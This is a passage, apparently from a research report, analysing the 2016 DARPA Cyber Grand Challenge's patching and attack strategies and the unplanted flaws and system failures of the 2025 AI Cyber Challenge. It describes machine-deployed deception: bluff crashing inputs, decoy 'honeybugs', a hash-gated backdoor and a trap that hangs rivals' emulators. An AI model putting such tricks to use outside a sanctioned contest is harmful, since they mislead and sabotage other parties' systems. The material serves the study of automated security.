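The machine submitted replacement programs 107 times. If that figure includes withdrawals, 78 patches and 17 withdrawals account for 95 of the submissions. The other 12 or so were probably repeats caused by a timing bug. The patch submitter sometimes failed to detect that a round had ended and sent another patch for the same program, which took the program out of service again. Team Shellphish estimated the total loss from downtime at around 17,000 points.

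Some of the withdrawals may have had nothing to do with the patches themselves. In round 39, Mechanical Phish patched a program called NRFIN_00066, and in the next two rounds the measured performance of all its other patched programs dropped sharply. Following its rule, the machine withdrew all those patches, which increased downtime and reduced protection. The team attributes the drop to interference between DARPA's measurements of different programs, and two other teams, Deep Red and CodeJitsu, told it that they had been affected too. The team knew what its machine would do after a bad reading, but had no reason to expect that patching one program would produce bad readings for all the others.

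The patches protected well against attack. Rivals exploited 12 of Mechanical Phish's programs, fewer than for any other machine. They exploited 14 of Xandra's, but for fewer rounds in total (61, against 68 for Mechanical Phish, counting each program separately). Jima fared worst, with 18 programs exploited over 189 rounds.

### The team that patched everything

Rebert, Mayhem's team captain, told Vamosi that one team, which he did not name, had "decided to patch everything" and that this hadn't worked out well. The team was most likely Shellphish, which calls its own strategy "always patch" and describes it as one of the worst it could have chosen.

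The only other obvious candidate is CodeJitsu, whose machine Galactica made 108 submissions, one more than Mechanical Phish. But Galactica may have replaced the same programs repeatedly, so its submission count doesn't show how many different programs it patched. Lunge Technology's archive lists the teams that replaced each program in each round, and a count across the whole game would give that number. Mayhem patched only ten programs.

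### What would have happened without the patches

After the final, Team Shellphish calculated what Mechanical Phish would have scored if it had made the same attacks but never patched. The team assumed that once a program had been exploited on any team's machine, the same attack would have worked on Shellphish's unpatched copy in that round and every later one. A second calculation kept this assumption but also removed all points for attacks, giving the score of a machine that connects to the game and does nothing.

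| | Score | Place | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Phish as it played | 254,452 | 3rd | $750,000 |
| Never patches | 267,065 | 2nd | $1,000,000 |
| Does nothing | 255,678 | 3rd | $750,000 |

The two recalculated scores differ by 11,387 points, which is roughly what Mechanical Phish gained from its attacks. Its own patches lost it 12,613 points, more than it gained from attacking, even though it exploited more programs than any other machine.

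We can estimate how the 12,613 points were lost. Based on fuzyll's count of the programs in play, a machine would have scored 284,400 if all its programs had run perfectly and it had neither attacked nor been attacked. The idle machine's score is about 28,700 lower, so it would have lost that many points to successful attacks. Mechanical Phish lost only about 6,800 points to attacks, 100 for each of the 68 rounds.

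| Effect of Mechanical Phish's patches | Points (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Losses to attacks that it avoided | +21,900 |
| Downtime | −17,000 |
| Slow patches, broken patches and measurement errors | −17,500 |
| Total | −12,600 |

The 17,500 is what remains after subtracting the other figures, so it includes any errors in them. Part of it may be bad luck. DARPA measured the average availability of Mechanical Phish's programs at 98.2 percent in their first round, before any patch could be running. This was the lowest of the seven systems, and the highest was 99.9 percent. If the shortfall lasted all game, Mechanical Phish lost about 5,000 points for reasons unrelated to patching.

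Even with that allowance, slow and broken patches lost nearly as many points as downtime, so the timing bug was only part of the problem. The patches would have saved as many points as they lost if successful attacks had been about 60 percent more common. The team had expected far more attacks than that. Jima's losses show that rivals exploited at least 18 of the 82 programs, or 22 percent, and Rebert recalls that fewer than half were exploited.

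### Would the rivals have behaved the same way?

These recalculations replay the recorded game with one machine changed, so they could be wrong if the other machines would have acted differently. A rival might have held back an exploit because it could see that everyone had patched the program. In that case, the record would make an unpatched machine look safer than it was. Team Shellphish thought this was unlikely to have happened often, because Mayhem had patched so few programs. That is a good argument because, for 72 of the 82 programs, anyone with an exploit for the original could have used it on Mayhem's copy, and the attack would be in the record.

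Assuming that an exploit keeps working in every later round probably makes unpatched programs look worse than they would have been. Attacks sometimes fail, and an exploit that worked on a rival's altered copy might not have worked on the original. fuzyll's baseline for an idle machine, 258,500 points, is higher than Team Shellphish's figure and would also have taken third place.

Team Shellphish left the other six scores unchanged, which is harder to justify, because rivals would have exploited an unpatched Mechanical Phish more often and earned more points. Mechanical Phish would probably still have finished second. It would have finished 5,029 points ahead of Xandra, and each extra success against one opponent was worth at most about 33 points. Xandra exploited only four programs in the final, and a program stayed in play for about 17 rounds on average, so Xandra would have had roughly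 68 chances, worth at most about 2,300 points.

Third place for the idle machine is much less certain. An idle Mechanical Phish would not have attacked anyone, so its rivals would have lost fewer points. Rubeus, in fourth place, finished 3,919 points behind the idle machine's calculated score. Rivals exploited Rubeus's programs in 87 rounds, again counting each program separately. If Mechanical Phish was the only successful attacker in 40 of those, Rubeus would have taken third place. On the other hand, Team Shellphish's method appears to count Mechanical Phish's own exploits among the attacks on the idle machine. Those attacks could not have happened, so the idle machine's score should be somewhat higher.

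Mayhem's score from round 40 onward is better evidence that an idle machine could keep up with the others. Mayhem was close to idle during that period, and its score is an actual result that doesn't depend on assumptions about how its rivals would have behaved.

The rate of attack also depended on faults unrelated to patching. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because a line of code accidentally left in made it skip every challenge consisting of several programs. The team attributes the rest of the shortfall to scheduling problems it had not identified. Without these faults and Mayhem's breakdown, there would have been more attacks, and heavy patching might have been worthwhile for a machine like Galactica. A team could not have predicted the value of its own patches without knowing about bugs in rival machines that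 the builders of those machines had not found.

### How much of this was due to the scoring

DARPA had good reason to penalize patching. Team Shellphish point out that small changes to a program are often enough to break an exploit. Without penalties, a machine could have rearranged its programs constantly without ever finding a flaw. The penalties also reflect real concerns, since people who run software worry about outages, slowdowns and updates that break things. Brumley notes that nobody will install a patch that breaks their system.

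DARPA chose the scoring penalties, though, and the result depends heavily on them. A program out of service scored nothing, while a program under successful attack kept half its points. For many real systems, a few minutes offline would be far less serious than a break-in. If an exploited program had also scored zero for the round, Mechanical Phish would have dropped to about 247,700 points and the version that never patched to about 238,000 at most, so patching would have been the better choice. Patching would also have been better if downtime had carried no penalty, because Mechanical Phish would then have scored about 271,500, against 267,065 without patches.

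The programs also stayed in play only briefly, for an average of 17 rounds, or about an hour and forty minutes, and a patch had to save more points than it lost in that time. On a server that runs the same software for years, a single five-minute outage hardly matters, although a permanent slowdown still does.

The scoring formula alone shows that an idle machine could do well, since it lost only 100 points whenever someone exploited one of its programs. DARPA could have calculated the machine's score in advance for any given number of attacks. With three times as many successful attacks, close to what Team Shellphish had expected, it would have scored just under 200,000. The *Shostack + Friends Blog* cites the idle machine's result as an example of how hard it is to design a scoring system. It also describes the result as a coincidence of the teams' scores, which is fair for third place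 but doesn't account for how well an idle machine could score.

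## Decoys and patching decisions in 2016

A patch was worth installing only if a rival was likely to attack, so each machine needed some way of estimating which flaws the six others had found. To mislead rivals, Mayhem sent fake attacks and Mechanical Phish put fake flaws in its own programs. Wherever the origin of a tactic is documented, a person, not a machine, thought of it.

### When to patch

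Rebert, Mayhem's team captain, told Vamosi that the best strategy would be to see one round into the future. A machine that knew in round 10 that a rival would break into the login program in round 11 could submit a patch at once. The program would be out of service in round 11, when nobody could attack it, and secure from round 12. With this foresight, the machine would avoid every break-in without installing unnecessary patches.

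Mayhem had to estimate this from signs in the game. Its builders assumed that if it found a flaw within a couple of seconds of starting on a program, other machines would find it too, so Mayhem patched. It had less reason to patch a flaw that took longer to find. Brumley writes that Mayhem might also hold back a slow patch unless someone seemed to be attacking.

The two-second rule made sense because the machines were so alike. Team Shellphish report that all seven finalists used the same fuzzer, American Fuzzy Lop, so a flaw that one machine found in seconds was probably within easy reach of the rest. Auto (2017), in *Re*, a mailing-list message about the final, quotes Chris Eagle's count that the machines proved flaws in 20 of the 82 programs, so a program picked at random had about a 24 percent chance of ever being exploited. Most of the proven flaws were stack overflows, like the one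 in the login program. A rule that picked out the easy flaws should have done better than a random choice.

It is hard to say how much better, because Mayhem broke down so early. In the first 49 rounds, rivals exploited seven of Mayhem's programs and seven of Mechanical Phish's, even though Mechanical Phish patched almost everything. Counting each program separately, the attacks on Mayhem lasted 54 rounds in total and those on Mechanical Phish 29, a difference of about 2,500 points. But Mayhem patched only ten programs in the whole game. If it patched each of them once, it lost about 2,000 points to downtime, while Mechanical Phish lost about 17,000. Mayhem's rule let in somewhat more attacks but saved far more points in downtime, though part of that saving came from the breakdown, after which Mayhem hardly patched anything.

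Mechanical Phish followed a simpler rule. In a program's second round, it patched the program immediately unless it had an exploit for it, in which case it waited one round so that the exploit could run before patching caused downtime. If it later withdrew a patch, it never patched that program again.

The team had considered three alternatives to always patching. The first was never to patch. The second was to patch when a rival exploited the program, which would have been ideal, but the team found such attacks too hard to detect. A crash report doesn't show whether the attacker gained anything, and replaying the traffic was unreliable because many of the programs behaved in complicated ways. The third was to patch only after Mechanical Phish had launched its own exploit, on the assumption that rivals would soon have one too. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that the team was undecided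 between this third rule and "always patch", and chose "always patch" a few hours before the final because its patches seemed so good.

The rejected rule resembles Mayhem's two-second rule, since both use a machine's own success as evidence about its rivals. By the team's own recalculation, Mechanical Phish would have scored 271,506 points with the rejected rule, 1,464 more than Mayhem's winning total. First place is doubtful, though, because this recalculation also leaves the rivals' scores unchanged, even though most of Mechanical Phish's programs would have stayed unpatched. Another 44 or so successful attacks on those programs, at up to 33 points each, would have kept Mayhem in first place.

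Xandra may have come closest to the ideal. According to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, people from that company and the University of Virginia built it. *Xandra*, its builders' account, ranks the machine first at preventing exploits, second at keeping its programs running well, and fourth at attacking. Team Shellphish suspect that it could tell when a rival was exploiting one of its programs and patched only then. Its high rank for availability fits this, because patching less often means less downtime. But this is a rival's guess, and unusually fast and secure patches could have produced the same ranks. Eagle's message points to files that show which attacks succeeded in each round. Comparing them with the rounds in which Xandra patched would be a good way to test the guess.

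### Fake attacks and fake flaws

Any rival that tried to analyse Mayhem's dummy attacks would waste time on them. Mayhem had a second decoy, meant to exploit the rivals' patching rules. DARPA's server told each machine when one of its programs had crashed, and Rebert's team thought that some rivals would patch straight away after any crash. So when Mayhem had an input that crashed a program but couldn't turn it into an exploit, it sent the input anyway. Mayhem lost no points if the attack failed, but a rival that patched needlessly would lose about 200.

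Rebert says only that the team hoped this would happen. It couldn't have worked on Mechanical Phish, which patched nearly every program early on, whether or not anything had crashed. The dummy traffic can't have occupied Mechanical Phish for long either, because a scheduling bug stopped it from analysing any traffic after round 15. Mayhem's builders couldn't have known about this patching rule or the bug.

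The crashing inputs that Mayhem sent as a bluff could have helped a rival, though there is no sign that they did. Mechanical Phish ran incoming traffic through each program and gave its fuzzer any input that reached new code, because a rival's attack could lead the fuzzer to the flaw. A machine with different exploit-writing tools might then have exploited a crash that Mayhem couldn't.

A bluff is hard to tell from a failed attack using only the scores. Rubeus, the Raytheon team's machine, and Jima attacked copies of the same command shell for 14 rounds without success. They may have been sending decoys or exploits that didn't work. To find out, someone would have to examine the attacks themselves or ask the builders.

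Mechanical Phish put its decoy flaws in its patched programs, which every rival could download. These flaws are sometimes called honeybugs, after honeypots, the decoy computers that defenders set up to attract attackers. One was a fake leak, in which the patched program wrote its secret random data to an output channel that other machines couldn't receive. A rival's analysis tool might detect the secret data leaving the program and build a useless PoV around it.

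Another was a fake backdoor. When the program received a particular four-byte sequence, it read eight more bytes, scrambled them with a random number, and used the result to set the two processor values that an attacker had to control to score. The scrambling kept the attacker from choosing those values, but an automated tool would probably take the backdoor for an easy exploit.

Team Shellphish also put a real backdoor in its patched programs, in case a rival installed one as its own patch. The program sent a 19-bit number, and the backdoor opened only for a reply whose SHA-1 hash began with that number, padded with zeros to 32 bits. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length value, and there is no known shortcut for finding an input that gives a chosen value. Since only 524,288 numbers were possible, Team Shellphish could work out all the replies beforehand. A rival would have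 had ten seconds to find a reply by guessing, which would have taken about 4.3 billion guesses on average.

The team also tried to make its programs difficult to analyse. It added code that would send a symbolic-execution engine down an enormous number of paths. It had also found a bug that made QEMU, an emulator (software that imitates a computer's hardware), hang forever when it took the square root of a certain kind of malformed number, so the team put that calculation into its patches.

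Of these decoys and traps, only the QEMU trick has a documented effect. It froze the organisers' display system while the system was showing an attempted exploit against one of Mechanical Phish's patched programs.

The other traps may never have had a chance to work. DARPA had wanted machines to search each other's patches for holes, but Team Shellphish, a strong competitor, was afraid to run its heavier analysis on rivals' patched programs because they might contain similar traps. It knew of no team that ran such analysis.

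Machines could also have copied each other's attacks. Team Shellphish considered holding exploits back to prevent this, but Mechanical Phish had no reliable way to tell whether a rival already had an exploit for a program. The team therefore settled for attacking as early and as often as possible. Brumley notes that rivals were also free to copy and submit each other's patches. Neither he nor Team Shellphish describes a case of one machine reusing another's exploit or patch.

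### Calculating when to attack and when to patch

These decisions can be analyzed with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. ForAllSecure's *Game Theory* describes a game in which a player who has found a zero-day, a flaw that nobody else is known to have found, can exploit it, disclose it, or do one and then the other. Disclosure doesn't protect anyone until they install the patch.

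*How Shall We Play a Game?* (Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2017) develops a detailed version and tests it on data from the 2016 final. Brumley and several members of Team Shellphish co-wrote it, so people from both machines' teams took part. It responds to an earlier model in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (Moore and colleagues), which considers actors who can both attack and defend. As Bao and colleagues describe that model, each player chooses once between attacking and disclosing, and whoever finds the flaw first should always attack.

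In the newer model, two players compete over one flaw for many rounds. A player who knows about the flaw can attack, release a patch (which also discloses the flaw), or stockpile the flaw, meaning keep it secret for later, while a player who doesn't know about it can only wait. One player's gain is always the other's loss. Attacking and patching both give information away, because the other player may copy the attack or work out the flaw from the patch.

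Neither player knows for certain what the other has found, so each keeps an estimate, *b*, of the probability that the other knows about the flaw. Suppose the other player has a probability *p* of finding it independently in any round, and a probability *q* of copying an attack. After a round without an attack, the estimate becomes

b′ = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)

and after a round in which the first player attacked but saw no sign that the other had copied it, it becomes

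b′ = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)(1 − q)

Mayhem's two-second rule was a rough way of estimating *p*, because rivals would probably soon find a flaw that Mayhem had found almost instantly.

Bao and colleagues solve the model for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player would do better by changing only their own. They calculate it backwards from the last round. For each possible situation, they add the points from the current round to the expected points from the remaining rounds, assuming that both players keep making their best choices.

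In a small example with invented numbers, machines A and B both run the login program, with three rounds left. A has just found the flaw, but B hasn't. A gains 10 points for each round it successfully attacks B. B would gain 30 for attacking A, which has more to lose. Each round, B has a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw on its own and a 50 percent chance of copying an attack, so if A attacks, B will have an exploit by the next round with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 percent. B attacks whenever it can, since it gains nothing by waiting. If A releases a patch, B installs it immediately, but A may be slower to protect its own copy.

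| A's plan | A's expected points if its patch works immediately | If A's patch works one round late |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in all three rounds | −13.2 | −13.2 |
| Stockpile the flaw, then attack in round 3 | −6.8 | −6.8 |
| Release the patch before round 1 and never attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack in round 1, then release the patch | +10 | −8 |

If A can patch quickly, it should attack once and then patch, the same order as in the rule that Team Shellphish rejected. If its patch takes a round longer, B has a 60 percent chance of hitting back in round 2. This gives A an expected loss of 18 points, so A should patch without attacking.

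Bao and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity. In one of their cases, the best strategy is to disclose the flaw first and attack two rounds later, when the other player is still partly unpatched. In another, both players should patch and never attack, which contradicts the conclusion that somebody always should. If nobody can copy attacks, both players in that second case attack until the end. If one of them patches more slowly, the other attacks. (The paper's patching figures don't match its own definition of them, so these results are difficult to check by hand.)

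The researchers then calculated how Mechanical Phish would have done if it had made decisions this way. They simplified the problem by treating the six rivals as a single opponent and, because the contest was not zero-sum, by optimising only one round at a time. In their first test, they estimated the rivals' abilities from the first 80 rounds and applied the model to the 11 programs in play after that. Mechanical Phish's score on those programs rose from 38,598.7 to 40,733.3. It improved on five of the programs and did no worse on the other six. Some of the gain came from removing a patch once its performance score showed that its overhead was too high.

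The second test covered the entire game but used only the first 15 rounds for the estimates. The machine assumed that patches would not lose it any points until it had seen the score for one. It finished with 268,543 points, 14,091 more than Mechanical Phish actually scored. That would have earned second place and another $250,000 in prize money.

The improvement is large, but never patching would have achieved about nine-tenths of it, scoring 267,065 in Team Shellphish's calculation. Patching after attacking scores almost 3,000 points more than the model. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the two groups used different methods and Team Shellphish identified the best simple rule only after the final, whereas a machine could have estimated the model's figures during the game. Still, most of the benefit seems to have come from patching less, with the elaborate calculation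 adding little.

Bao and colleagues also assume that the players' abilities are public. A player could pretend to be weak by never attacking, but they leave such deception for future work. The model therefore can't show whether Mayhem's decoys were worth sending, since the decoys were meant to give rivals a false estimate of what Mayhem had found.

### Seven sets of rules in one game

A machine using this model could have made moves that its builders had never listed, such as withdrawing a patch after one round in a particular situation. People would still have defined both the actions it could choose from and the score it tried to maximise. Anyone with the same figures could repeat the calculation and get the same move. The finalists' documented strategies gave their machines less choice than this model would have.

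The machines did produce exploits that nobody had written. Their builders supplied the methods, but the machines calculated which bytes to send, and at DEF CON, Mayhem exploited a flaw that had defeated skilled people. So the machines came up with new attacks, but not with the known rules for when to patch, attack or bluff.

The least predictable events happened when rules that different people had written separately interacted. Team Shellphish wrote code to hang a rival's emulator, and it froze the audience display because the organisers were using an emulator to draw the pictures. Similarly, Mechanical Phish's rule for withdrawing patches worked as intended, but it withdrew them because the performance readings were wrong. Mayhem's silence probably also reduced the number of attacks, which made other machines' patches less valuable. Nobody could have predicted these results from one machine's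 code. A full-length rehearsal with all seven machines on DARPA's equipment might have revealed some of them, and the records made most of them fairly easy to explain afterwards.

A surprising move in the records alone would not show that a machine had chosen its own strategy. Someone would first have to search its code for a rule that produces the move, then rerun the machine from the same state to rule out a bug or chance. (Searching the code would reveal much less about the language-model agents of 2025.) Researchers can check Mechanical Phish this way because Team Shellphish released its code. In January 2017, the team knew of no other finalist that had released its code, so one of the other machines could have used an unscripted strategy, though there is no evidence that any did.

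The move should also depend on what the machine stands to gain. Suppose Mayhem's builders had never thought of sending crashing inputs, but Mayhem began sending them to rivals that patched after every crash, and not to Mechanical Phish. If it stopped in a rerun where patching lost a team no points, that would be good evidence that it had worked out the bluff on its own.

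## Vulnerabilities nobody had planted

A machine can also surprise its testers without any strategy, by finding a flaw they didn't know was there. According to a news report, one of the 2016 teams found such a flaw. In the 2025 final, all seven systems found at least one. The organisers wanted the machines to find flaws but had not expected these particular ones.

### Why a search finds unknown flaws

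Suppose the login program has a second flaw. After copying the user's name, it checks the last byte, at position length − 1, and deletes it if it is a line break. If someone sends a name with a stated length of zero, the program reads position −1, one byte before the 64-byte space begins. The program's author deliberately left out the check on long names to test the machines, but never thought about empty ones.

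A fuzzer can't distinguish the planted flaw from the other one. It changes the fifth byte and monitors the program's behavior, and it can try zero as easily as 200. An agent that reads the code may find either flaw. The author's own repair rejects lengths above 64 but leaves the second flaw in place.

What a search finds depends mainly on how much of the program it can reach. GrammaTech says its 2016 machine, Xandra, extended its reach by learning from ordinary traffic. DARPA required each program's author to supply a generator that could produce millions of sample sessions, which the machines could record and use as a starting point. But some programs gave each user a random code to repeat back, so a recorded session failed when Xandra replayed it. Xandra therefore looked for text that both sides had used in the recording but that was missing from the program's new replies, and tried replacing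 it with the new code. When this worked, Xandra's fuzzer could explore everything behind that check, including any mistakes the author had made there.

Such mistakes are common in real software. Brumley (2018) reports a study in which Mayhem examined 37,391 programs from the Debian version of Linux for about five minutes each. It produced 2.6 million crashes from 13,875 previously unknown bugs, and 250 exploits that would have given an attacker a command line. Given these results, it is unsurprising that the systems of 2025 found unplanted flaws in millions of lines of real code. Such flaws were less likely in 2016, because the programs were small and written with security in mind.

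### Confirming a flaw that isn't on the list

A referee can confirm a flaw they didn't know about, because the PoV demonstrates it. In 2016 the organisers only had to see that the exploit worked. In 2025 they ran the input on a copy of the project built with sanitizers, checks that stop a program when it misuses memory or performs an undefined calculation. The empty name might do no visible harm in an ordinary copy of the login program, but a sanitizer would report the access to position −1.

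The crash also has to be repeatable. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers ran an input 100 times by default, because some flaws appear only after several runs. One of the planted flaws in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash on the second run. Some systems tested their inputs only once, so they threw away valid PoVs.

To check whether a crashing input triggers a new flaw, an organiser can repair the planted flaw and run the input again. If the program still crashes, either the repair is incomplete or the input triggers a different flaw, and someone has to read the code to find out which.

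### The unintended vulnerability of 2016

There is very little evidence that a team found an unplanted vulnerability in 2016. Nextgov's *Highlights from DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a short introduction to a video, reports in one sentence that a team discovered an unintended vulnerability. It doesn't name the program or the machine, or say whether the machine used the flaw against its rivals. DARPA's announcements on the day of the final and the next day don't mention the discovery.

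Nextgov quotes Mike Walker, who ran the contest, as saying that machines in the final had patched many of the flaws activated in their software within minutes, and in DARPA's second announcement he praises how fast they responded to attacks. He was talking about the flaws as a group, so neither remark shows that one machine attacked with the unintended flaw and another detected the attack and repaired the program.

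A patch that appears soon after an attack wouldn't prove that the machine was responding to the attack either. Mechanical Phish patched almost everything, whether or not anyone was attacking. To prove a response, someone would have to find the rule in the machine's code or a log of the decision.

Because the rules required a round of downtime, even a machine that submitted a patch in the same round as the attack could not have had the repaired program running until six to twelve minutes later.

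The public data may be enough to answer the remaining questions. A researcher could take the PoVs that succeeded, repair the planted flaw in each program, and see which PoVs still worked. The researcher could then use the event's archive to find which machine sent them, against whom, and when the rivals changed their copies of the programs. The job is manageable because the machines proved flaws in only 20 programs. The method would fail if the machine had crashed the program without exploiting it, because there would be no successful PoV to test.

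### One real flaw in 2024, then many in 2025

In the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge, nearly 40 systems worked on versions of five real projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite3 and Apache Tika. They found 22 planted flaws. DARPA (2024) announced that they also found one real bug, in the SQLite3 database engine, and that it was disclosed under that project's rules for reporting bugs. The announcement doesn't name the team or describe the bug.

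A year later there were many more. Zhang and colleagues count 25 distinct real flaws in ten projects, and the systems patched 12 of them. (Here "patched" means that a system submitted a successful patch during the contest, not that the project adopted it.) Their tables give the following picture:

| Project | Real flaws | What went wrong | Known flaws in the same challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDFBox | 9 | mostly ran out of stack space or memory | 9 |
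| POI | 4 | mostly ran out of memory | 5 |
| curl | 3 | heap buffer overflow, abort, invalid memory access | 2 |
| shadowsocks-libev | 3 | integer overflow | 5 |
| little-cms | 1 | integer overflow | 2 |
| mongoose | 1 | memory leak | 1 |
| systemd | 1 | abort | 4 |
| Wireshark | 1 | stack buffer overflow | 6 |
| hertzbeat | 1 | ran out of memory | 0 |
| healthcare-data-harmonization | 1 | ran out of stack space | 0 |

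Most of these are less serious than the word "vulnerability" may suggest. PDFBox and POI are Java libraries that read PDF and Microsoft Office files. A malicious file that exhausts their memory can stop a service but doesn't give an attacker control of it. Only two of the 25, in curl and Wireshark, are clearly overflows of the kind in the login program. Under the stricter 2016 rules for PoVs, most of these finds would probably not have scored.

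The jump from one to 25 is partly due to the size of the final, which covered 24 scored projects instead of five. The number of finds per project also rose, from 0.2 to about one, so size can't be the whole explanation. But more than half of the finds came from PDFBox and POI. Without those two libraries, the average would have been about 0.5 per project.

The 24 projects are part of OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software, although the organisers added some of them to the service for the contest. In the projects that OSS-Fuzz was already testing, the systems found flaws that conventional fuzzing had missed or not yet reached.

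### Why DARPA announced only 18

The official count in August 2025 was lower than the 25 real flaws that Zhang and colleagues report, ten in C and 15 in Java. Carney, who managed the program for DARPA, gave 18 in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, six in C and 12 in Java. He also listed 11 patches, all for the Java flaws. Three of the patches came without a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

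Neither source explains the difference, but timing is one likely reason. Carney spoke soon after the final and said more information would follow once disclosure was complete, while Zhang and colleagues had the full competition database and months to examine it.

They may also have used a broader definition of a flaw. Their ten C flaws include four integer overflows, calculations whose results are too large for the space reserved for them. The C standard doesn't define what happens then, but such overflows often don't affect security. Without these four, their C list has six entries, one in systemd. Carney's six also include one in systemd, which he marks as a "replay" without explaining the term. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that DARPA may have counted only the more serious C flaws.

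This wouldn't explain the three extra flaws in Java, which may come from how each side grouped similar crashes. When a program runs out of stack space, many different inputs can produce nearly the same crash report, and deciding whether nine reports from PDFBox come from nine mistakes or six takes a close reading of the code. The systems had this trouble with planted flaws too. Five in shadowsocks-libev were in one function and differed only by line number, and some systems treated them as one.

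### From a crash in curl to a report

The heap buffer overflow in curl was a contest find that reached the people who could fix it. It turned up in a challenge that gave the systems six hours to examine a change of 657 lines across 27 files. The organisers had planted two flaws there, a misused format string and a write outside a memory block, but not this one.

A system first had to produce an input for one of curl's 17 harnesses that made the program access memory past the end of a block. The sanitizer stopped the program and reported where this happened. The system then sent the input to the competition server. The organisers reproduced the crash and had to distinguish it from a crash caused by the planted write, which could produce a similar report.

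The next step was to tell curl's maintainers. Kudu Dynamics, which helped to run the contest, worked with the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) and the security firm ADALogics to coordinate the reporting of all the real flaws. The organisers had altered this version of curl, so someone would need to check whether the flaw existed in the version people use. Then the maintainers could decide how serious it was and write or accept a fix.

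Zhang and colleagues report that the maintainers of every affected project have been told, but that some of the flaws were still unpatched at the time of writing, so they leave out the technical details. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper which fix corresponds to the curl overflow, or whether the maintainers used a machine's patch or wrote their own.

### What the organisers could predict

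The organisers knew the systems would submit inputs that crash programs, because that was the task. They also expected some crashes to come from real flaws, and included challenges with nothing planted in them to see what the systems would find. Zhang and colleagues mention eight such challenges in their text, but their tables list 12: seven whole projects and five large code changes, one of them more than a million lines long.

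Those 12 challenges produced only two of the 25 real flaws. The other 23 came from challenges that also contained planted ones. PDFBox and POI account for 13 of these, but even without them, ten of the remaining 12 real flaws came from challenges with planted ones. The number of harnesses didn't predict where real flaws would turn up either. OpenSSL had 30 and the network library nDPI had 55, and neither yielded one. So the organisers could predict that someone would find real flaws, but not which software they would be in.

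A flaw is usually easy to explain once a system has found it. A programmer can reproduce the crash with the input that triggered it and trace it to the faulty line. It is harder to explain why one system found the flaw and another missed it, because the records of what the systems did are incomplete.

An unexpected target could have been dangerous if the machines had been free to act on their discoveries. In 2016 they did use the flaws they found to attack, but only through DARPA's server and on an isolated network. GrammaTech says that DECREE's seven system requests made the machines useless outside the contest, so an exploit for one of these programs had no other victims. The flaws found in 2025 were in software that people use, but the competition server only tested the PoVs it received, and the organisers kept the details private while they contacted the maintainers.

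Carney's schedule held back the challenges and competition data until October, pending disclosure to the maintainers. But four of the seven systems became public on the day of the announcement, and the other three were due within the month. Anyone could have run the systems on the same projects and perhaps found the same flaws before the maintainers fixed them.

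## Systems that stopped during the 2025 final

Six of the seven systems that found those flaws also had faults that lost them points during the final. Three of the six, including the second- and third-place systems, largely stopped scoring partway through, and their builders could do nothing about it, as with Mayhem in 2016.

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases averaging about 20 hours each. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers had no particular plan for which project went into which phase. Atlantis, the winner, stayed active in all seven. A working system could still earn points in the later phases.

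| System (in order of rank) | When it largely stopped scoring | Cloud spending | Language-model spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | – | $73,900 | $29,400 |
| Buttercup | after phase 3 | $18,500 | $21,100 |
| RoboDuck | after phase 4 | $20,300 | $11,500 |
| FuzzingBrain | – | $63,200 | $12,200 |
| Artiphishell | – | $54,900 | $2,900 |
| BugBuster | – | $38,700 | $1,100 |
| Lacrosse | after the early phases | $7,100 | $600 |

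The three systems that stopped also had the lowest cloud computing costs, which makes Buttercup's efficiency harder to judge. Trail of Bits (2025), in its announcement of the result, credits Buttercup with "remarkable efficiency", at $181 per point against $263 for Atlantis. Some of that is probably real, because the company designed Buttercup to run cheaply, but costs also stop adding up when a system stops working. The announcement doesn't mention a stop, and Trail of Bits wrote it before DARPA had given the teams all the data from the final.

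### A full disk and a crashed scheduler

Phase 3 included a challenge built from Wireshark, the largest project in the final. Wireshark has 47 harnesses, and compiling them produces 20.9 GB of files. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system needed about 1 TB of disk space for this challenge. That is roughly the size of 47 copies of the build, so the estimate probably assumes a separate copy for each harness. A system with a full disk may be unable to build the next project or save inputs that cause crashes.

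Zhang and colleagues think this challenge probably caused the problems in both Buttercup and RoboDuck. They also found signs that RoboDuck wasn't cleaning up old jobs, since its records from phase 3 still showed language-model activity on phase 1 challenges. These jobs would have used up resources that the Wireshark challenge needed.

The explanation fits Buttercup well, since its score levelled off right after phase 3, but fits RoboDuck less well, because it kept scoring for another phase. A gradual build-up of unfinished jobs could account for the delay. The size of Wireshark can't be the whole cause, because the other systems received the same challenge and at least four of them kept working. The records are so incomplete that this explanation remains only the most likely hypothesis.

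The explanation for Lacrosse is firmer because its team published a postmortem. The system had a master scheduler, a central machine that handed out all the work. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the postmortem, the scheduler ran out of memory and crashed, and the system couldn't recover. After that, its only output was more than 1,200 PoVs for a single planted flaw.

Lacrosse's method of recognising duplicates helps explain that number. It compared hashes of the inputs, and changing one byte of an input changes the hash. In the login program, messages with stated lengths of 180 and 181 trigger the same flaw, but a system that compares hashes would treat them as two discoveries. Duplicates carried no penalty, but these submissions were worth only 1.5 points in total.

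Lacrosse's scheduler was an obvious weak point. lkmidas (2025), BugBuster's main tester, wrote about the rival systems in *Two-year Recap* about 12 hours before DARPA announced the results. He had watched the other teams' interviews, and as he understood it, Lacrosse's worker machines communicated only with the central one. Lacrosse could switch to another language model if one failed, and could have several models vote on a decision, but neither precaution helped when the scheduler crashed. He also believed that a single Python process distributed all of RoboDuck's work. If so, RoboDuck had a similar weak point, though there is no evidence that this process failed.

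### Faults in the systems that kept running

Atlantis failed on every challenge from the Java library POI. These challenges contained seven planted flaws. The only sign of activity was a heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is still running. Anyone watching only that signal would have thought Atlantis was working on POI.

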